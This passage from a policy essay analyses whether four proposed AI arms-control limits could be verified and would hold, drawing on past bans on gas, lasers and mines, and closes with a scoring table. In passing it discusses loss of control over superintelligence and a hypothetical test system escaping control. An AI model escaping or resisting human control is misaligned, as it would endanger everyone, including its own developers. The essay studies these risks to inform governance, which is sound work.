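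Researchers have made progress on parts of the problem. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. These proofs can now certify that a particular model produced an answer, or that a training step used the declared data, but they take a lot of computation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, but does not address hidden computers. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) find that power readings alone are weak evidence of how much computation took place, but are much more useful when inspectors can also repeat the declared work.

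Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. An inspector who can walk through a data centre needs fewer sophisticated instruments. But governments worry most about giving that access, as Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control would predict.

### A declared training run

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) shows what verification would involve through a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Under it, nobody could carry out a training run above a certain size without declaring it in advance and allowing monitoring. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, chose an agreement that would warn each country of the other's progress without stopping either from building anything. Companies would keep records that are hard to alter, and a joint office would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access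 if something did not match.

Daley doesn't specify the size, so this example uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act. A company declares a run on 10,000 H100 chips. At 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they reach the threshold in about 23 days. The inspector needs to know how many chips the company has, how it connects them and how busy they are. The inspector must also repeat a sample of the work on trusted computers to confirm the declaration, and check that the chips did nothing else.

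That last check requires very accurate accounts. If inspectors cannot account for 10 per cent of the cluster's capacity, that share could complete another run of 10²⁵ operations in about eight months. With 1 per cent, the same run would take more than six years. But the draft treaty on superintelligence sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, which even 1 per cent could reach in about eight months. A stricter limit therefore requires monitoring that is both more extensive and more precise.

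The inspector would also learn things unrelated to compliance. The same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysts and military programmes. Daley expects monitoring to show how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

Inspections could also come too late. Inspectors who read the records once a month might not discover an undeclared run of this size until it had finished, and by then the developer might have copied the model. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start with extra inspections and could extend to lost market access. Chemical weapons inspectors who find a hidden stockpile late can still destroy it, but AI inspectors could not be sure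 of finding every copy of a model.

### Better monitoring and better spying

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. If that is right, these tools would remove the main obstacle in Coe and Vaynman's model.

Daley doubts that any tool can reveal so little. Even simple confirmations that each run followed the rules could show how often a laboratory experiments. Records of broken chips could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, or store it until better AI could analyse it.

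A government that fears spying will share less data. The other side will then doubt its compliance more and ask for more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it also helps them discover secrets, so Daley thinks it could make agreement harder.

This may overstate how cautious governments are. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections in 1987 without knowing what future analysts might learn from them. Baker and colleagues note that the two countries even told each other where their nuclear bases were. But a data centre may reveal far more about the rest of an economy than a missile base does.

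Daley also argues that governments decide politically how much proof is "adequate". In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the two numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

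Opponents of a complete test ban emphasised that a country might muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity, while supporters emphasised how difficult that would be. Both arguments had some technical basis. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to present every imaginable form of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. Supporters could make the opposite mistake and accept a weak check because they want the agreement.

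Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Engineers would design the monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the inspectors collected, kept and shared. Researchers have used this approach to reduce leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that it would work against a hostile state across a whole agreement.

Daley also wants independent experts to test claims about cheating under conditions agreed in advance. Where the details are sensitive, a trusted panel would publish its conclusions and margins of error but keep its methods secret. Daley wants joint tests to begin before governments fix their negotiating positions. An international group of scientists did this for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds. These remedies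 would slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

### What training compute leaves out

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Lowering the compute threshold for inspection as training becomes more efficient brings in more companies and smaller sites. Baker and colleagues doubt that states could prevent a particular AI ability from spreading forever. They think monitoring the most advanced models would give governments time to prepare defences before others can build similar models.

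*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with the draft treaty's limits on research. Inspectors could monitor the computing power researchers need to test their ideas and the few people who can advance the field. But ideas are easier to hide than chips, and as AI takes over more research, there may be fewer people to interview.

Growing supplies of computing power create a similar problem for a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that agree to stop advancing. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that secretly breaks the agreement can reach the most advanced level from before the pause faster, leaving the other less time to respond. Even if monitoring costs half as much in the model, the agreement lasts less than three years. Limits on making chips could give governments more time, but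 Baker and colleagues warn that such limits would be costly.

Models can also improve without another training run. Reasoning models do better on some problems when they use more computation for each answer, and a threshold on training computation does not include this extra computation. Developers can spread training over several sites, so inspectors may have to add up activity across companies and countries.

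A limit on new training does not cover models that already exist. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing a model's weights so that they cannot leave one data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. This could work for a model that a company keeps to itself, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

### Checking the other three limits

Human control over nuclear launches would be extremely hard to inspect, because it depends on software and procedures inside some of a state's most secret systems. Fujimoto and Benz describe American plans to link nuclear communications to a wider military network that uses AI to organise and analyse information. An inspector who examined the nuclear part might learn how the United States commands its other forces. This case fits Vaynman and Volpe's forecast better than data-centre monitoring does.

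Autonomous weapons raise the same problem in much larger numbers. A software change might let a drone that needed a pilot's approval for one attack choose its own target in the next. Inspecting the drone would not show which setting an army had used in battle. Harack and colleagues expect governments to resist detailed checks on such weapons even when better tools exist. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is easy to understand, but wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose the victim.

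A ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons would be easier to monitor in one respect, because a public release is visible and inspectors would not need to find every hidden data centre. Anyone can test a freely downloadable model, but only after its release.

When a company keeps a model on its own computers, outsiders cannot easily tell which version they are using. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm from public documents and ordinary access that a company was offering the model it had tested. It proposes rules on when companies must disclose changes, and legal protection for independent testers. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage. A company could therefore test the right model honestly and still miss a dangerous ability.

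### Is it enough to detect violations afterwards?

The Geneva Protocol and the laser ban rely on victims noticing and reporting an attack. The reports give other states a chance to respond before the next attack, though they come too late to protect the first victims.

Autonomous weapons come closest to this pattern. A single unlawful attack usually does limited harm, so a late response could still prevent others. But investigators would need evidence of who or what selected the target, and the attacking army may hold the only records. A rule against visible results, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, would be easier to check, but the law of war already forbids such attacks.

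Waiting for a violation of the nuclear limit would mean waiting for a launch. By contrast, observers could notice the release of a dangerous biological model before anyone used it to make a weapon. They could punish the developer and perhaps deter others, but they could not retrieve the copies.

Whether a cap on training can be verified well enough depends on how dangerous the resulting model would be. If the model gave a country only a modest advantage, other states could respond after seeing it in use and later restore the cap, as they restored the ban on gas after the First World War. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues fear, inspectors would have to detect a violation before training finished, which would require the close monitoring that governments are most likely to see as spying.

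## Military value, stigma and great-power support in the case of AI

Armies have mostly kept to the bans on poison, expanding bullets and blinding lasers without any inspections, so weak verification alone would not necessarily make a limit on AI fail. Armies need little monitoring when a rule forbids something they have little use for. The four limits compared here differ greatly in how much military value armies would have to give up. They are human control over nuclear launches, the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, a ban on releasing models that help with biological weapons, and a cap on training compute.

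### How armies used AI in 2026

The United States went to war with Iran in late February 2026. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* said the war gave many national security specialists their first view of how armed forces use AI and autonomous weapons. Khanna (2026) reports in *$54 Billion for Killer Robots?* that American forces used AI targeting tools to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In July they used one-way drone boats for the first time, to attack an Iranian naval base.

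Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the $225.9 million the office had the year before. A speaker quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* said the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the Pentagon had anticipated in its own rules.

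These figures, which are requested amounts rather than actual spending, show that the Pentagon values AI highly, but they are weaker evidence about the weapons the ICRC wants to ban. An uncrewed boat may still have a human pilot, and an officer may still decide whether to strike a target that a computer suggests. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armies have in a few cases used drones that can strike independently but have not deployed them widely.

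### Are there substitutes?

Armies could give up blinding lasers partly because they had dazzlers, which blind people temporarily. Crootof notes that American forces used dazzlers in Iraq and that temporary blinding often achieves the same military result as permanent blinding.

The obvious substitute for an autonomous weapon is a remotely piloted one, but it works less well when the enemy jams the radio link, when one operator must direct many drones, or when there is no time for a person to react. The ICRC's proposal would still let autonomous weapons attack objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and incoming missiles, against which speed often matters most. Remote piloting is a better substitute when the targets are people, though jamming is still a problem.

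Most nuclear powers would give up little military advantage by keeping humans in control of nuclear launches. An automatic system could react faster than a president and retaliate after an attack had killed the country's leaders. But a government can get much of the same protection by hiding missiles in submarines and authorizing officers in advance to retaliate. A country with a few vulnerable missiles might value automation more.

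An army gains almost nothing when a developer publishes a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. A ban on release instead burdens developers and scientists. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) describes a model for discovering medicines that took six hours to suggest 40,000 possible biochemical weapons. Suggesting a toxic molecule is much easier than making and using it, but the example shows how closely related helpful and harmful abilities can be. Instead of publishing such a model, developers can keep it on their own computers and give people access through a service with safeguards.

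A cap on training compute would rule out models that have no comparable substitute. Armies and companies could do more with existing models, but they would give up better ones for intelligence, logistics, weapons design and the whole civilian economy. The lawyer Lena Trabucco observes for the Hoover Institution that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Of the limits on AI, a low cap on training compute is the most exposed to that problem.

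### Harm without a distinctive wound

Gas burned soldiers' lungs, and landmines tore off legs. But an autonomous weapon may kill with an ordinary bullet or bomb, so a photograph of the victim cannot show what campaigners object to. Campaigners have looked for analogies instead. The phrase "killer robots" brings to mind films about machines that hunt people, and a 2015 letter signed by thousands of AI and robotics experts called autonomous weapons the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

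The letter compares the weapons to a cheap, common rifle, which conveys how easily they could spread. Comparing them to film robots attracts more attention but can make the problem look like science fiction. Officials dismissed blinding lasers as science fiction in the 1980s.

A shocking event can do more than an analogy to prompt a ban. Newspaper reports of wounds from dum-dum bullets helped bring about the ban of 1899, and Iraq's gas attacks helped produce the Chemical Weapons Convention. Trabucco warns governments against waiting for a comparable AI catastrophe before they act.

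Even a catastrophe might not clearly stigmatize AI. If a targeting program misidentified a school as a barracks, the army could blame outdated intelligence or the officer who approved the strike. After a biological attack, investigators might never learn whether the attackers had used a model, or which one. If the people who fear extinction are right, a disaster caused by superintelligence might leave nobody alive to write a treaty.

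Limits on AI in nuclear launches and biological misuse can draw on some of the stigma attached to older weapons, as the campaign against blinding lasers drew on the stigma attached to gas. But most people would judge a company that published a general-purpose model without adequate safeguards much less harshly than someone who spread a disease. Training a large model carries even less stigma. Many people fear superintelligence, but companies present each more capable model as an achievement.

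### Should campaigners copy the campaign against mines?

In 2020, the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier ones against landmines and blinding lasers. They concluded that it followed those campaigns too closely.

Opponents of mines argued that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. Opponents of autonomous weapons made a similar argument, but software may become better at making that distinction. In the experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, greater accuracy removed much of the public's opposition. Rosert and Sauer therefore recommend arguing that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity by treating a person as an object, an objection that better accuracy would not answer.

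One objection to the dignity argument is that it would also apply to artillery, since a shell cannot respect its victims and the gunner may never see them. Supporters can reply that a person at least decided to fire at that place and time. This reply does not distinguish autonomous weapons from landmines, but someone who accepts the dignity argument may be willing to condemn both.

Rosert and Sauer also advise campaigners to ask for a legal duty to keep human control, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, not a category of weapon, and operators may use it for some tasks and not others. The campaign has moved in this direction. On the website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, Stop Killer Robots calls for new law "to ensure human control over force" and criticises "digital dehumanisation".

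A duty of control fits the technology better than a ban but may make a weaker taboo. A rule never to use gas is easy for everyone to understand, while a rule to keep enough control leads to arguments about how much is enough, as happened in the talks on the experts' text.

Their last recommendation was to seek majority voting within the CCW before taking the talks elsewhere. They argued that the convention uses consensus by custom and that its text does not strictly require it. They thought it was too early to leave, because only 30 members supported a ban and no influential government was leading the effort. Most members now support negotiations and seven countries are leading the effort, so the case for leaving is stronger than it was in 2020. But neither a vote nor a separate treaty would bind the powers that refuse to join.

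### What the great powers have supported

The United States and Russia voted against negotiations on autonomous weapons. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises Washington Post reporting, says they also forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, and removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably. The changes came during about 15 hours of closed talks, and some smaller delegations could not keep up. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) notes that the Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen.

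A government may oppose an international rule and still follow a similar one at home. The Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons called for human judgment and compliance with the laws of war. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not published one by late September. The new policy will be better evidence of American intentions than the UN votes, because it will determine what American officers may do.

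China abstained in the General Assembly's October vote. China can appear moderate without accepting limits on its own forces as long as the United States and Russia block a treaty.

The United States and China have been more willing to restrict each other's general-purpose AI than their own. Lamberth and Scharre explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the American export controls of October 2022 were meant to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. China's draft controls of October 2026 would restrict the export of some of its AI technology. A cap on training would require each country to hold back its own companies, and neither has proposed one.

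The United States and China have both endorsed human control over nuclear launches, at least in principle. The bar on releasing dangerous AI systems has less support and depends mainly on the European Union and on companies' voluntary promises.

### Companies as a separate power

AI companies can attach conditions to a model, change it after delivery or refuse to supply it. Chemical firms lobbied over the gas treaties and manufacturers advertised blinding lasers, but those companies did not write rules for how an army could use their products.

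Anthropic tested this power when it refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that the Defense Department responded on 4 March 2026 by naming the company a supply chain risk. The government had never done this to an American firm. Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products within six months.

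Claude was already part of Maven, a military system for handling intelligence and targets. Vision of Humanity says Claude turns intelligence reports into plain language, while the Washington Post reports that American forces used it to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not keep its model out of the war. One company can make a limit more visible, but it can't enforce that limit on a government that can look for a more willing supplier.

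Employees may also resist military uses of AI. In May 2026 Fortune reported that Google DeepMind's workers in Britain had voted to unionise over military AI contracts. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so their staff could have more influence than workers in an ordinary arms factory.

Companies have the most influence over the limits on releasing and training models, the two that apply directly to their own work. If all the leading developers refused to publish a dangerous model, the ban on release could work for a time without a treaty. However, a company that observes a limit may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the companies a training cap would restrict have the most money invested in larger models.

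### Is the laser ban a good precedent?

Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that states should ban fully autonomous weapons as they had banned blinding lasers, before armies used them. It found five similarities between the two debates:

- Both weapons offended the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". These phrases come from the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that protects people where no specific treaty does.
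- Both threatened civilians as well as soldiers.
- Both could spread to terrorists and repressive governments.
- States disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited them, and a specific treaty could settle the matter.
- Both used technology with legitimate purposes, which a careful ban could protect. The laser treaty did not stop armies from guiding bombs or doctors from operating on eyes.

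Crootof replied that these similarities leave out what made the laser ban succeed. Of twelve factors drawn from Crootof's own work and Watts's, only public campaigning clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The laser ban covered a well-understood weapon with a good substitute. Autonomous weapons could do things no other weapon could, they did not necessarily cause unusual suffering, and there was no agreement on which weapons counted as autonomous. Crootof also said that armies were already using such weapons, while Human Rights Watch said that fully autonomous ones did not yet exist. They disagreed partly because they used different definitions, which supports Crootof's point that the category was unclear.

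Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this reply. It accepted that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but argued that this made an early ban more urgent. That is a good reason to want a ban, but also a reason to expect armies to resist one, since they will be reluctant to let only their enemies have a weapon that could transform warfare.

Crootof's argument is strongest against a ban on all autonomous weapons. Several of the twelve factors depend on how negotiators write the rule. A ban limited to weapons that target people would be narrower and require armies to give up less. Crootof also proposed regulating autonomous weapons through a framework treaty, with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability and the spread of the weapons.

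Scharre and Lamberth take a position between Crootof's and Human Rights Watch's, arguing that a ban on all military AI is unworkable but that states may agree to prohibit particular uses. Nineteenth-century states could not have banned industrial technology from war, but they did ban some of its products, including exploding bullets. The diplomatic record since 2015 fits Crootof's forecast better than Human Rights Watch's hopes, because the main military powers have refused a binding rule. That record does not refute Scharre and Lamberth, who never expected agreement to come easily. Leading powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss limits on weapons, often with modest results.

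### Clear rules and early timing

"No AI" is a much less clear rule than "no gas". Armies use software to sort photographs, plan deliveries and predict when engines need repair, and people disagree about which of these programs count as AI.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest basing limits on something outsiders can see. Governments that fear swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Some Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. A ban on all small armed drones would be clearer, but armies would have to give up much more, since they would lose piloted drones as well. Negotiators may have to choose between a narrower ban that is hard to apply and a clear one that armies will refuse.

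The other limits have different problems of wording:

- A rule that a person must decide on a nuclear launch is easy to state. But a tired officer with two minutes to act might simply approve whatever the computer recommends.
- A training cap gives an exact number, but the number does not mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous.
- A bar on releasing models that "seriously help" with biological weapons depends on expert judgement about how much help is serious.

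The nuclear limit has an advantage because governments can adopt it before anyone relies on automatic launches. That early period is ending for autonomous weapons. According to ABC News, Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate easily.

A ban on releasing models has to hold for each new generation. Lamberth and Scharre note that developers published open equivalents of two leading models, GPT-3 and DALL·E, within 14 and 15 months. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA model, but someone leaked it. If one developer holds back a dangerous model, the delay lasts only until another developer publishes something similar. Developers had exceeded the proposed training cap before anyone drafted it.

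### Might fear of losing control be enough?

One objection to the whole comparison with older weapons is that an AI system nobody can control would threaten its owner as well as the enemy. Gas mainly threatened the enemy, although the wind could blow it back. Governments might therefore refuse to build uncontrollable AI out of self-interest, even without stigma or good verification. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues depends on a version of this argument, since it treats superintelligence as a danger to everyone, including the country that creates it.

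A simple example shows when self-interest would be enough. Suppose a government values life under a training limit at 0, winning a race to superintelligence safely at 10, losing the race safely at −10, and losing control of the AI at −100. Let p be the government's estimate of the chance that a single country's project ends in loss of control.

- If the rival keeps the limit, breaking it is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p. The government gains by breaking the limit if p is below about 9 per cent.
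- If the rival breaks the limit, staying out is worth −10(1 − p) − 100p. Suppose that joining the race gives an even chance of winning and does not change the overall danger. Joining is then worth −100p, which is always better than staying out, short of certain disaster.
- If joining doubles the danger, because both countries hurry, it is worth −200p. The government then does better to stay out if p is above about 9 per cent.

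The values are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Fear restrains a government only if its leaders think the danger is large. Once a rival has started, they must also believe that their own restraint makes disaster less likely.

Leaders may not believe either claim. Lamberth and Scharre warn that armed forces see AI as "game-changing", and that exaggerated belief in its precision and reliability could make it seem less dangerous. Trabucco thinks major powers fear that restrictions would leave them vulnerable in an arms race. Leaders could accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still think their own engineers would control it better than a rival's.

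Biological weapons give another reason for caution. The Soviet Union built a large secret biological weapons programme even though a contagious disease can spread back to the country that releases it. Its leaders may have expected vaccines, secrecy or careful targeting to protect them, just as a government might trust its own safeguards on AI.

Self-interest should support limits most strongly where leaders can easily picture the danger to themselves. A mistaken nuclear launch would bring retaliation within the hour, so a president has a strong reason to keep humans in charge of the decision whatever other countries do. Publishing a model that helps terrorists also endangers the country that publishes it. An unreliable autonomous weapon may kill its own side's soldiers, but armies have long accepted some accidents in return for an advantage. Superintelligence would be the greatest danger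 if the warnings are right, but leaders would have to accept those warnings before seeing the harm themselves.

Evidence of danger could change policy more than moral argument could. If American and Chinese scientists both showed their governments a system that escaped control in a test, each government would have a reason to stop even if it did not trust the other. But each could interpret ambiguous results to suit its own plans.

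### Scoring the four limits

The table uses the same scale as the table for the five older prohibitions, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). The scores are judgements about conditions in December 2026. "Autonomous weapons" means the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, and "training cap" means the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations.

| Feature | Nuclear launches | Autonomous weapons | Release of dangerous biological models | Training cap | Reasons | Confidence |
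|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military marginality | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | People can order a launch, and pilots can replace some autonomous weapons. Armies gain little from public releases but a great deal from better models. | Medium; the next war could change how armies value autonomy |
| Stigma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Nuclear and biological weapons already carry stigma, and the public dislikes machines that choose human targets. Training a large model is respectable. | Medium |
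| Verifiability | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Software settings are hidden. Outsiders can see a release and count many chips, but tests of models and searches for hidden sites are unreliable. | Medium; new tools could help with the cap |
| Great-power support | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | The United States and China agree in principle on nuclear launches. The United States and Russia oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons, and no government sponsors the cap. | High for autonomous weapons and the cap |
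| Bright line | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | A person may approve a computer's choice without thinking. "Serious help" has no agreed test, while the cap is an exact number. | Medium |
| Reciprocity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A rival cannot see who controls a launch and gains nothing by publishing a dangerous model of its own. It could answer the other two violations in kind if it detected them. | Low |
| Early timing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Armies have used autonomous weapons in a few cases. Published models cannot be recalled, and developers already train above the cap. | Medium |

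The scores add up to 7 for nuclear launches, 6 for biological models, 5 for autonomous weapons and 4 for the training cap. On the same scale, the landmine ban scored 4 and the other older bans scored between 8 and 10. The totals are only a rough guide. Low military value and a bright line together best explained which of the older limits held, and none of the four AI limits clearly has both. The nuclear limit comes closest. The training cap has the clearest wording but forbids the most valuable activity.

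The 0 for the training cap's military marginality is the score most likely to change. It is based on the assumption that governments expect larger models to help them. If they became convinced that a model above some size would escape their control, they would no longer see training it as a military advantage.
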